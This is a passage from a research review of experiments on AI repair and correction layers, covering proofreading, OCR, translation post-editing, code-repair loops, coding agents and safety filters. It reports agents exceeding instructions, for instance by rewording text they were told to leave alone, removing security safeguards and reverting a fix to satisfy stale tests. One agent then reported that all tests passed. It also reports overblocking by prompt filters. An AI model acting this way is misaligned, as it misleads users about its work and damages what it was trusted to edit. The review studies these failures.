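Most of the published evidence comes from small or old models. Zhang tested no commercial models, Li's three were already outdated when the paper appeared, and *Reflection or Re-Generation?* used models from 2024 and early 2025 in its largest experiment. Even the newest models with published results are several releases behind the strongest ones available in December 2026.

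Those newer models mostly show small gains or losses. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% on multiple-choice maths and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. Gemini 3 Pro gained one to three points on Stav and colleagues' SAT and BBEH questions. Liu and Meng's results, a gain of 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and a loss for GPT-5, fit this pattern.

Tie and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little because they already check their work before they answer. That is plausible, but high initial accuracy alone would produce the same result. Effects this small are also hard to measure. The multiple-choice maths test had 709 questions, so GPT-5-mini's drop comes to about three answers per run.

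## Experiments on automatic correction of text

A text corrector handles hundreds of words at a time, nearly all of them already right, whereas a model revising its answer to a maths problem has only one result to get right. Over-correction is common partly because language models learn to produce likely text, so they tend to replace an unusual but correct word, such as an old spelling or a rare surname, with a more common one. Asking a model for corrections also encourages it to make changes, as it does in self-revision. Models trained on human edits have a further problem, because professional editors often fix mistakes and polish style in the same pass, and the training data doesn't mark which changes were necessary.

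For all of these tasks, the uncorrected text can be surprisingly hard to beat.

### Grammar and proofreading

Proofreading systems correct spelling, grammar and punctuation, and some also check facts. Kai and colleagues ran several language models on Chinese professional writing and counted how many edits each made per 100 characters. They compared a plain prompt, a single pass with web search, two passes (language first, then facts with web search), and an agent that lists problems before editing.

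| Edits per 100 characters | Language and factual errors | Language errors only | Factual errors only | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits needed | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain prompt | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, single pass | 0.94 | 1.09 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, two passes | 1.29 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 1.15 |
| GLM-4.7, single pass | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
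| GLM-4.7, agent | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

In a single pass, DeepSeek-V3.2 edited error-free paragraphs more heavily than the paragraphs with the most errors. It would make about five edits to an error-free paragraph of average length (466 characters). Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, edited both kinds of paragraph at almost the same rate.

The prompts told the models to change only clear errors and not to reword sentences to make them smoother. The models still reworded them, often with the explanation that the new version was "more formal" or "more standard".

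Splitting the work into two passes lowered precision for every model. With Kimi-K2.5, 65% of the edits from a single pass matched the reference corrections, compared with 47% from two passes, and both versions corrected about two-thirds of the errors. Kai and colleagues think that the second pass makes more stylistic changes because the first has already cleaned the text, which fits the break-even formula. They also suggest that the first pass rewords sentences, which makes the second pass's corrections harder to place.

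The agent made fewer edits to error-free text than a single pass did, cutting them by 64% with DeepSeek-V3.2 but only about 9% with Qwen3-235B. Kai and colleagues credit the step of listing problems first, which may filter out edits that are matters of taste. But the agent also had a tool that rejected any edit it could not match to one exact place in the text, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

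GLM-4.7's agent made the fewest edits to error-free text of any system, but even its rate of 0.15 per 100 characters would be too high for some uses. The agent would make about 15 unneeded edits in 10,000 characters of published text, where commercial proofreading products found about four real errors. Whether it would still be worth running depends on how many of those 15 edits do harm, which an edit count doesn't measure.

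On the same test, only 20% to 25% of the three commercial products' edits matched the reference corrections. The test probably understates their quality, because it has only one reference per text. Kai and colleagues also had people check more than 16,000 of the products' suggestions on real text, and the reported error rates imply that the checkers confirmed roughly two-thirds. However, that check left out punctuation and formatting, and much of the text came from online forums, where errors are more common.

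### Scanned text

Rerunning OCR on millions of old pages is impractical, so many projects try to repair the existing text instead. Without the page image, the corrector has to guess at badly garbled words. Correctors of speech transcripts have the same limitation if they don't receive the audio.

The HIPE-OCRepair-2026 competition, run by Ehrmann and colleagues, tested systems from four teams on newspapers and books in English, French and German from the 17th to the 20th century. Three of the eight test sets came from German books. For two of these, the organisers degraded the page images before running the OCR software, which allows comparison of the same kind of text at different error rates.

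| German book pages | Characters wrong before | Characters wrong after the best system | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not degraded | 0.40% | 0.29% | 28% |
| Slightly degraded | 2.40% | 0.54% | 78% |
| More degraded | 5.46% | 0.82% | 85% |

On the cleanest pages, the best system's net gain was about one character in 900, so damaging one more correct character in every 900 would have erased it. Ehrmann and colleagues name over-correction of nearly clean text as a recurring problem, but net figures don't separate how much of the shortfall comes from new errors and how much from old ones the system missed. The few errors on a clean page may also be the hardest to spot.

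The weighted average error rate across all the test sets was 2.26% before correction. A system from the National Library of France and the company Mistral AI reduced it to 0.50%, the British Library's to 1.06%, and the University of La Rochelle's to 1.76%. The winning team had first trained its model on about 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of documents from before 1900. This exposure to old spellings probably makes the model less likely to modernise them. The British Library used general-purpose models with a prompt.

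La Rochelle's system removed about a fifth of the errors on balance, but it was much less consistent. On average, the share of passages it improved exceeded the share it made worse by 36 percentage points, so it may have made as many as 32% of passages worse. Performance dropped when the team added a detector that marked probable errors in the prompt, which the team attributed to a lack of training data.

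Some systems included safeguards against bad rewrites. One from ENSIAS, an engineering school in Morocco, rejected any output less than 0.35 times or more than 2.8 times as long as the original. This check catches a model that stops after one sentence or repeats itself endlessly, but it would accept a rewrite that dropped half of an article. This was the system that improved most French passages while raising the overall French error rate.

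The winning team used a stricter method, in which a judge checked outputs for invented text, missing text and over-correction. When the judge flagged a problem, the system tried again, up to three times. The share of flagged outputs fell from 42% to 6%, though some of that fall may come from bad rewrites that got past the judge on a later try. More convincingly, the team reports that the whole set of safeguards, which also sent heavily changed documents to a larger model, lowered the error rate on its validation texts by 27%.

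### Machine translation

In automatic post-editing, one model repairs another's translations. Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) note in *Confident but Wrong* that no system in a 2023 competition improved on the unedited English–Marathi translations. To look for an explanation, they used about 66,000 English-to-Sinhala translations that professional editors had corrected. They trained small models to imitate the editors and measured how many word changes per 100 words each output needed to match the editor's version. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 1B, including tests on Marathi and Tamil.

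| Text | Changes needed without repair | Difference after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sinhala, literature | 24.98 | 0.87 worse |
| Sinhala, news | 7.93 | 0.02 better |
| Sinhala, Wikipedia | 14.89 | 0.01 better |
| Sinhala, maths and health | 24.30 | 0.68 worse |
| Sinhala, deliberately weak translations | 59.19 | 2.30 better |
| Marathi | 22.93 | 0.69 better |
| Tamil, news | 20.57 | 1.21 worse |

Repair helped the worst translations most, as the break-even formula predicts. Translation quality doesn't explain the rest of the table, though. Repair improved the Marathi translations but damaged the Sinhala literary ones, even though the two sets were about equally good beforehand. The Sinhala news translations were by far the cleanest and hardly changed.

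Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that the literary editors handled the same kind of fault in conflicting ways, leaving the model no rule to learn. About half of the edits to the literary texts were matters of taste, but this was also true of the Wikipedia texts, on which the model did no overall harm, so a large share of optional edits can't fully explain the problem. Removing the stylistic edits and retraining did not help, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Wijesiri and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

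They also tried to make the editor change less by penalising any word that didn't appear in the nearby part of the original translation. With a suitable penalty, the gain rose from 2.30 to 3.98 on the weak translations and from 0.69 to 1.20 on Marathi. On the literary texts, Gemma 3 1B did best when the penalty was so strong that it essentially copied the original translation. A larger version of the model gained 0.15.

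Wijesiri and colleagues tried relaxing the penalty when the model was confident in an edit, but this did worse than a fixed penalty in every comparison. On the literary texts, the model's confidence could not distinguish unnecessary edits from correct ones, because it gave their words nearly the same average probability (0.80 and 0.81, respectively).

A stronger model did not solve the problem. GPT-5.2 received 200 of the literary translations, with instructions to fix only real errors, leave style alone and change as little as possible. The unedited translations needed 28.82 changes per 100 words. After GPT-5.2's edits, they needed 37.51, or 34.93 when the prompt included five examples, two of which left the translation unchanged.

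In another version, GPT-5.2 first decided whether each translation needed editing. The human editors had left 54 of the 200 unchanged, and GPT-5.2 flagged 48 of those for editing. In terms of the earlier formula, its detector had a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 89%, so it barely distinguished translations that needed editing from those that didn't.

These tests favour leaving the translation alone, because the reference is an edited copy of that same translation. If GPT-5.2 replaces a good sentence with an equally good one, the score gets worse. Nobody judged the quality of GPT-5.2's versions directly, so some of the measured damage may be harmless rewording. Such rewording is still a fault in a layer that should correct only errors, but a much smaller one than mistranslation.

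### Factual claims

A false sentence can be fluent, so factual editors need evidence from outside the text. Most retrieve evidence on each claim, check the claim against it, and edit where the two disagree. An early example is RARR, which Gao, Dai and colleagues published in 2022. It writes questions about the text, searches the web for answers, and uses a language model to check whether the text agrees with what it found. If not, RARR prompts the model again to revise the text, and discards revisions that change too much. FactCorrector follows a similar procedure.

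Retrieval makes automatic correction much more accurate. On Kai and colleagues' paragraphs with only factual errors, three large models without search corrected an average of 27% of the errors, and 17% of their edits matched the reference. With search in a single pass, they corrected 72% of the errors, but still only 42% of their edits matched the reference. (The averages exclude DeepSeek-V3.2 because its reported scores without search are identical to its scores on another set of paragraphs, probably through a copying mistake.)

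Automated correction can add errors when it relies on bad evidence. Kai and colleagues describe an agent checking a paragraph of correct government statistics. Its search returned two results that supported the text and one that contradicted it. The agent noticed the conflict, searched again, found that the contradicting source was out of date, and kept the original figures. An editor that acted on the contradicting result would have replaced a correct number with an outdated one.

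Factual editors can also delete correct claims, as FactCorrector did, and even a correct edit can make the rest of a document inconsistent. Suppose a paper says that a method succeeded in 62% of trials and later that it worked "in most cases". If an editor correctly changes 62% to 42%, the later sentence becomes false. *EditPropBench* (2026) tested whether language models update the claims that depend on such an edit in scientific manuscripts. Even the strongest system missed roughly 30% of the difficult ones, which are implicit or freely worded. A check of the edited number alone would count these repairs as successes, because the number itself is right.

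Sometimes a repair makes a serious error harder to notice. In one of Kai and colleagues' medical examples, the text misspelled a diagnosis of urethritis, but the symptoms it described pointed to vaginitis. Models often corrected the spelling and left the wrong diagnosis in place. A reader might have stopped at the typo and looked again, but the corrected sentence gives them no reason to. The models generally corrected fewer errors in paragraphs that mixed language and factual errors than in paragraphs with only one type. GLM-4.7 with search corrected 66% of errors in mixed paragraphs, compared with 72% in paragraphs with only language errors and 78% in those with only factual errors.

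### Damage over many edits

The largest experiment on side effects, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), tested whether language models can carry out a long series of editing tasks without damaging the document. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python programming. The experiment is not about repair, so it is relevant to repair layers only because it shows how unintended changes build up when a model edits the same text repeatedly.

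Each task comes with an instruction that reverses it. In the accounting example, the model splits a charity's ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers can measure damage by comparing the result with the original, without a reference answer. They chained ten round trips, or 20 edits, and ran each edit in a fresh session in which the model was given only the current version.

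Each field had its own program, which extracted a document's content and scored how much of it survived. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing the original amount as 0.2 kilograms or reordering the ingredients doesn't. The documents were real, mostly three to five thousand tokens long, and the model also received related documents that it didn't need.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows the average score for six of them and the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

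| | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The three frontier models in the study performed best but still lost an average of 25% of document content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Python was the exception, with 17 models keeping at least 98% of the content, the level that Laban and colleagues consider ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields, and no model reached it in more.

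A short test would have missed some of the differences. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

Most of the damage came from a few bad edits, although the averages suggest a steady decline. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for about 80% or more of the total loss, depending on the model, and many of the others were nearly perfect. A user who spot-checks a few edits may well see only good ones. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones more often altered it, which is harder to notice.

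The losses also slowed down. If Claude Opus 4.6 had lost the same proportion in every round trip as in the first, its final score would have been 55%, not 73%. A likely reason is that some documents and tasks are much more fragile than others and break early. But in a longer run, GPT-5.4 fell from about 73% after 20 edits to 59% after 100, and it was still losing content.

This differs from the repeated repair passes described earlier, which settle at an accuracy where fixes and breaks balance. Here the model is not told to look for earlier damage and has no copy of the original, so the recovery rate is close to zero, and with any harm rate above zero the content keeps shrinking. A repair loop that keeps the original and compares each new version with it avoids this, at least for changes the comparison can detect.

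Damage was worse in larger documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 kept 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded documents raised its score on the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%. Tasks that reorganised a whole document caused more damage than local changes, so repair layers that make small edits may do less damage.

Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of six points. A program can replace one word and leave everything else untouched, but the models often wrote out whole files themselves instead. GPT-5.4 used code more than the older models did and lost only three points.

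The tools were basic, and Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) warns against reading too much into the result. It calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that commercial systems can limit such damage with verification steps and specialised software. The benchmark also allows no human review between edits, and few people would reorganise the same document 20 times without checking it.

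The models it tested are several releases behind those available in December 2026, and progress has been fast. GPT-4o scored 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%.

A more recent test suggests that unwanted changes are no longer the main problem in single edits. *WordEval* (2026) had newer models edit Microsoft Word files and checked both that the requested change was there and that the rest of the file was intact. Claude Opus 5 produced 59 valid files that failed these checks. In most of them, the model had made the requested change incorrectly, for example by choosing the wrong style of shadow. Only five failed mainly because the model made a change in the wrong place or one that nobody had requested. Each failure received a single label, so some of the others may also have contained unwanted changes. The result may not hold for long chains of edits, where even a rare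 side effect has many chances to occur.

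## Experiments on automatic repair of code

Code is easier to check than prose because a computer can run it. A repair layer for code can use tests to find errors, to decide whether to accept a repair, or both. But tests and security scanners cover only part of what a program has to do, and a repair can break the rest without failing any check.

### Repair without tests

Wang-Lin and colleagues studied how a model repairs code without access to tests. They collected 40 C++ programs for each of 20 programming-contest problems, asked the model to fix any bugs in each program, fed the result back in, and repeated. The model saw neither its earlier versions nor the contest problem, so it had to infer from the code what the program was for. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether each version was correct.

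One editor made a single edit per pass, aimed at the most important bug it could find, and the other rewrote the whole file. The table gives the rates per pass with no randomness in generation. Programs that started correct also have a repair rate because the loop sometimes fixed errors it had introduced.

| | Broken programs repaired | Correct programs damaged | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
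| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, single edits, started correct | 6.2% | 29.3% | 17% |
| Same, started wrong | 2.3% | 26.1% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file, started correct | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20% |
| Same, started wrong | 10.1% | 7.3% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single edits, started correct | 4.1% | 42.4% | 9% |
| Same, started wrong | 0.4% | 44.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file, started correct | 1.6% | 9.9% | 14% |
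| Same, started wrong | 1.9% | 6.3% | 23% |

In seven of the eight rows, the loop would lower accuracy on any set of programs if more than a quarter of them were already correct. The exception is Gemini rewriting whole files that started wrong.

The rates depend on how long the loop runs. The runs in the table stopped as soon as a version repeated. With some randomness in generation, runs could last 100 passes, and all the whole-file rates fell below 2%. The programs had presumably stopped changing long before the end of those runs, so most passes neither fixed nor broke anything.

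Some repair attempts stopped because the model had begun to undo its own work. In one program, Gemini changed the length of a piece of text from l − k + 1 to l − k, then changed it back on the next pass. Its explanation for the first edit supported the original length. The loop kept no record of earlier versions, so it could not detect that the model was reversing its own edits.

Such cycles were much more common with single edits than with whole-file rewrites. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can keep a program's logic consistent when it rewrites the whole file, whereas a single edit may need a second one elsewhere to work. They also suspect that the model has learned one correct way to write each program and treats other correct ways as bugs. However, only the single-edit prompt asked for written reasoning, so the size of the edit may not be the only cause.

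The researchers also found a direction in Qwen's internal activity that tracks whether the model considers code buggy. When they shifted the activity away from "buggy", the model stopped editing completely, so every correct program stayed correct and every broken one stayed broken. The shift therefore lowered the harm rate only by eliminating the repairs as well.

These results are weak evidence about current coding agents. Both models are small and far from the frontier, and the repair loop did not include the program's expected output. Without it, a person would also struggle to choose between l − k and l − k + 1.

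### Protections that disappear

Repeated editing may also weaken a program's security while its ordinary functions keep working. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, had GPT-4o revise ten short C and Java programs for ten rounds. The abstract reports 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, an often-repeated figure, but the paper never gives the counts behind it. The increase can't be relative to the original programs, because those had no known vulnerabilities.

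Most of the experiment also wasn't about repair. Only one of the four types of request asked for better security.

| Request | Vulnerabilities found over ten rounds | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Improve performance | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve this code" | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

The last row is the relevant one for a repair layer because the programs started clean, so it works like a test on error-free inputs. GPT-4o sometimes replaced standard encryption functions with its own faulty versions, or added layers of protection that didn't fit together. The experiment can't show whether the same requests would do more good than harm on code that needed fixing.

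*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 96 sequences of ten revisions by GPT-4o. A static-analysis tool, which scans code for known dangerous patterns without running it, found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the programs. The figure was 28.6% when the requests were for better security.

An obvious remedy is to scan each revision and reject any that adds a vulnerability. Chen and colleagues tested this on a different model, GPT-5-Nano. They also had Claude Opus 4.5 review the first and last versions for weakened protections that the scanner would miss.

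| Check after each revision | Programs with more serious vulnerabilities, by the scanner | Programs with more hidden weaknesses, by the reviewer | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Static analysis | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Static analysis and tests | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |

With static analysis as the check, the scanner's count looked perfect, but the reviewer found more hidden weaknesses than when there was no check. A scanner looks for bad code, so it can miss the removal of a safeguard. In one example, the model was asked to simplify a program and deleted the function that validated user input. The scanner flagged nothing because the program still built its database queries safely. The deletion didn't yet create a vulnerability, but it removed a second layer of protection. In another example, the model was asked for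 an administrator shortcut and did create a vulnerability, a route around the permission checks.

Whether scanning makes hidden losses more common is much less clear. The percentages fit 12 and 20 programs out of 96, and a simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.12. Adding tests to the scanner brought the figure back to 12.5%, which would be odd if scanning itself caused the losses. Chen and colleagues suggest that clean scans led the model to make larger rewrites, but it changed almost the same number of lines with and without the scanner. A single language model also made all the judgements about hidden weaknesses, and people confirmed only the three examples in the paper.

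The paper's own system lists the safeguards in a program before each revision and rejects revisions that remove them. It lowered the share of programs with hidden weaknesses to 2.1%, or about two in 96, a drop too large to put down to chance. The tradeoff was that it completed only 77% of the requested changes.

### Two counts of the same regressions

Agyekum and Santos designed their study of cloud-configuration code partly to test Shukla and colleagues' claim. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote files that set up servers, storage and access permissions. A scanner checked each file against a list of security rules and returned any failures to the model, which then tried again, for up to five rounds.

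On average, the share of security checks passed rose from 73.2% at the start to 83.1% after three rounds. Unlike the models in the two earlier experiments, these models were told which checks had failed, and they had many errors to fix.

Of the 5,968 runs, 13.8% had at least one regression by the loose count and 3.3% by the strict count.

Suppose a file sets up two encrypted storage areas and a repair leaves one unencrypted. The strict count misses this regression, while the loose count includes it. But the loose count can also include damage that never happened, because it requires only that a check passed somewhere before the repair and fails somewhere after it. A file with one encrypted and one unencrypted area meets that definition even if the repair changes neither.

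The choice of count can change a comparison between models. When the models received extracts from security documentation, 33% to 41% of Mistral's runs and 2% to 5% of Gemini's had regressions under the loose count. Under the strict count, neither model had any. Mistral tended to write files with more parts, which created more opportunities for a mixed result under the loose count.

Both percentages also understate how often a repair step does damage. At least 1,528 of the runs had no two consecutive versions that could be compared, so no regression could be detected in them. Counted by repair step, the figures are 24.8% and 5.2%, and the true rate presumably lies between them.

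Many regressions were temporary. The failed check later passed again in 36.6% of cases by the loose count and 44.0% by the strict one, usually on the next round. A loop that stops at the first regression would miss some of these recoveries. But in 28.5% of runs, at least one check went back and forth between passing and failing, much as Gemini's edits did in the blind loop. The three checks that did this most often all concerned access permissions.

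The pass rate drops slightly in the last round, a change that is not visible in best-so-far scores. This drop is weak evidence of damage because the round-four average covers 1,393 runs and the round-five average only 1,029. Finding out whether round five did harm would require comparing the same 1,029 files before and after it.

Steps with regressions changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other steps, and most involved adding, removing or reorganising whole parts of the file. Agyekum and Santos conclude that models should make minimal repairs. That seems sensible for configuration files, where the parts are fairly separate, but whole-file rewrites did less damage in the blind-loop experiment. Harder repairs may also need more lines and carry more risk however the model makes them.

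The study can't settle whether hidden protections disappear, because it measured security with the same scanner that guided the repairs.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Researchers encountered the same problem with ordinary tests long before language models could write code. Early repair programs generated many small changes, or patches, and kept one that passed all the tests. In 2015, Smith and colleagues repaired small programs using one set of tests and checked the patches with a second, independently written set. Some patches passed the first set but failed the second. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) credits them with the term "overfitting patch" for such patches.

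*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews that work and what followed. Smith and colleagues found that better tests during repair led to better results on the independent tests. They also found overfitting in patches by novice programmers, so the problem isn't limited to machines. Another audit from around 2015, by Qi and colleagues, found that some reported repairs didn't properly pass even their own tests. In one setup, the program under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter was used to help check the results of its own tests.

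The problem persists in newer systems. Many researchers measure coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. One audit that Wu and colleagues describe took 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's selected tests and ran all the developers' tests on them. Sixty-eight patches (7.8%) failed. Automatically generated tests showed that 260 of the patches behaved differently from the developers' own fixes, but a difference isn't necessarily a mistake. Reviewers examined 77 of those 260 patches and judged 22 wrong, four right and 51 unclear.

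When an agent writes its own tests, more wrong patches pass, and further repair can increase their number. In another experiment in the review, models revised their patches until the patches passed tests generated by a language model.

| | Passed generated tests before revision | Of these, failed the hidden tests | Passed after revision | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
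| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision produced 22 more passing patches for each model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correct patches rose by eight and wrong patches that passed rose by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were nine and 13. Both models solved more problems after revision, so it helped if a wrong patch that passes does little more harm than one that fails. But a wrong patch that passes is usually more harmful, because developers can see from a failing test that something is wrong.

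More tests don't always help. If a tool generates tests from the behaviour of the faulty program, some of them will pass only if the fault remains. In an older experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, adding generated tests reduced regressions in 16 of 19 cases, but made the repairs more complete in only two cases and less complete in two others. Stricter tests can also reject good patches. When researchers strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, they had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 problems because those tests depended on details of the developers' own solution.

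### Current agents that run tests

The best recent evidence on regressions comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), which gave ten agents sequences of 20 requests based on the real histories of 140 Python projects. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were among the strongest public models in autumn 2026. Each request started a new conversation, but the agent worked on the code left by the previous request. The agents could run the project's tests and write their own, and hidden tests recorded their errors.

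In 23% to 43% of the sequences, depending on the model, the agent broke something that had worked while handling a later request. The agents had nearly always run tests, but in 59% of the requests that failed the hidden tests, their last local test run had passed.

Outdated tests can even cause the damage by acting as a faulty detector. In one sequence, an early request removed a colon from the way a program formats dictionaries, but two of the project's old tests still checked for it. When Claude Fable 5 was later asked only to add a function for lists, it saw those tests fail and put the colon back. It then reported that all 87 tests passed.

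Those breakages happened during ordinary development, but Cuadron and Gupta also tested repair directly. Whenever hidden tests failed after a request, they told the agent only that its work had failed verification and gave it one round in a new conversation to fix the problem.

| | Sequences complete at the end, without repair | With repair | Sequences where something broke, without repair | With repair |
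|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 50.0% |

Across the ten models, repair raised the share of complete sequences by 1 to 22 points and the share of sequences in which something broke by 3 to 9 points. Most of the gains in completion were statistically significant, as were four of the ten increases in breakage. Repair had a positive net effect, judging by the first two columns. These are a better guide than the last two, which count anything that broke at any stage, even if the agent fixed it later.

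When the message named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 changed more code, repaired more failures, and broke other tests more often. It repaired 44.5% of its failures in one round, compared with 16.8% with the bare message. But 12.0% of those rounds broke another test, compared with 7.2% with the bare message.

Cuadron and Gupta also sent false alarms, telling agents that correct work had failed. When the conversation continued from the original work, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra changed the code in about 99% of cases but broke it in only 1.4% and 1.7%, respectively. After false alarms in a new conversation, where agents had to work out again what the code was for, agents broke a passing test more often. This happened in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases across five models when one correct submission in ten was rejected.

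These figures can be used to estimate how likely an error should be before a detector requests a repair. In a continuing conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 28.7% of its real failures, so requesting a repair breaks even when the work has about a 5% chance of being wrong. For Claude Opus 5.5 in a new conversation, the repair rate was 16.8% and false alarms caused damage 9.5% of the time, so the break-even chance is about 36%. Both estimates ignore new damage to work that really was wrong. The comparison is between different models, but it suggests that an agent that remembers its work can tolerate many more false alarms than one that doesn't.

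Newer models don't always break existing tests less often. *TensorBench* (2026), a test of agents on a framework for numerical computing, counted the patches that broke at least one existing test. The share fell from 27.1% with Claude 4.6 to 16.1% with Claude 4.7. Each new version of OpenAI's Codex completed more tasks than the last, but the share rose from 28.1% in version 5.3 to 36.7% in 5.4 before falling to 23.6% in 5.5.

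An agent can also avoid regressions by submitting fewer patches. In *TDAD* (2026), agents received a map of the tests that a change might affect. They submitted no patch in 26% of cases, up from 14%, and the share of problems they solved fell from 31% to 29%.

There is less evidence on new vulnerabilities, and it comes from older agents. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) manually confirmed 44 new vulnerabilities in patches from the agent OpenHands, across 11 problems. Three other agents each added two to four. The developers' own patches for the same benchmark also contained weaknesses, including ways for an attacker to run commands, but in different places.

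### How often human fixes add bugs

Human programmers often break working code too. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 5,741 Linux kernel bug reports in which about half of the bugs were regressions. In Google's Chromium browser project, the figure was 51%. Bug fixes cause some of these regressions, and new features and other changes cause the rest. Agyekum and Santos cite a study of 78 vulnerabilities that bug fixes had introduced at Mozilla. The developers had rarely discussed security while making those fixes.

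These figures are the share of reported bugs that are regressions, not the harm rate, which is the share of changes that break something. If a project makes 1,000 changes and users report 100 bugs, half of them regressions, then roughly 5% of the changes broke something. One can't compare the 51% for Chromium with the 23% to 43% for coding agents, which is a share of 20-request sequences.

The usual benchmarks can't be used to measure the human error rate, because their builders treat developers' patches as correct. Cuadron and Gupta kept only sequences in which those patches passed every hidden test, which sets the measured human error rate to zero. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), a study of agents' security fixes, calls for a direct comparison with human fixes. In a fair comparison, people and agents would fix the same bugs, and both sets of fixes would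 be judged with tests written by someone who had seen neither.

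## Experiments on safety filters and rewriters

The most detailed experiment on repairing answers about violence or self-harm is a July 2026 study by Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and Goodfire. It relies on a lot of human labelling because only people can judge whether such answers are harmful.

Trained annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm. GPT-5.1 answered 961 of them and GPT-4 the other 289, with outside filtering switched off. Annotators then rated the harm in every prompt and answer as safe, low, medium or high. Ratings of medium or high counted as harmful, so 618 of the prompts were harmful but only 46 of the answers were. Seven of those 46 answers were rated high. One answer rated medium described how the thumbscrew, an early modern torture device, broke people's bones.

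### Where to put the filter

The study's two main measures are shares of all incoming prompts. Usefulness is the share for which the user sees a harmless, relevant answer, and harmful exposure is the share for which the user sees a harmful one. A blocked conversation counts toward neither. A refusal counts as relevant if it refers to what the user asked, but a stock refusal does not count as relevant.

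In three arrangements, Microsoft's commercial filter, Azure AI Content Safety, screened only the prompts, only the answers, or both. In a fourth, it screened the answers and a rewriter replaced the ones it flagged.

| | Usefulness | Harmful exposure | Conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.68% | 0% |
| Prompts screened | 47.8% | 1.28% | 49.8% |
| Answers screened | 85.7% | 2.40% | 9.6% |
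| Both screened | 45.8% | 0.96% | 52.1% |
| Answers screened and rewritten | 95.0% | 2.40% | 0.2% |

Screening the answers blocked 16 harmful ones and 104 useful ones, or 6.5 useful answers for each harmful one. Screening the prompts as well blocked 18 more harmful answers and 498 more useful ones, or about 28 useful answers for each harmful one. So the extra screening is worthwhile only if showing a harmful answer is at least 28 times as bad as withholding a useful one.

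Prompt screening removes so many useful responses because the models had already given harmless answers to 581 of the 618 harmful prompts. The size of this loss depends on how one values refusals. Only 41 of the 622 conversations that the prompt filter blocked began with a harmless prompt. In the rest, the user saw a standard policy notice, which counts as useless, instead of the explained refusal or safe answer that the model would usually have given, which counts as useful. A developer who is content to answer harmful requests with a standard notice would see a much smaller loss. The label "harmful" is broad, though, and includes a prompt about fetish dating apps that annotators rated high for sexual content.

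Screening answers has practical drawbacks that the two measures don't capture. The system has to either hold back each answer until it is complete or retract it after the user has started reading. If the model is an agent that can send emails or delete files, a check on its final answer may come too late.

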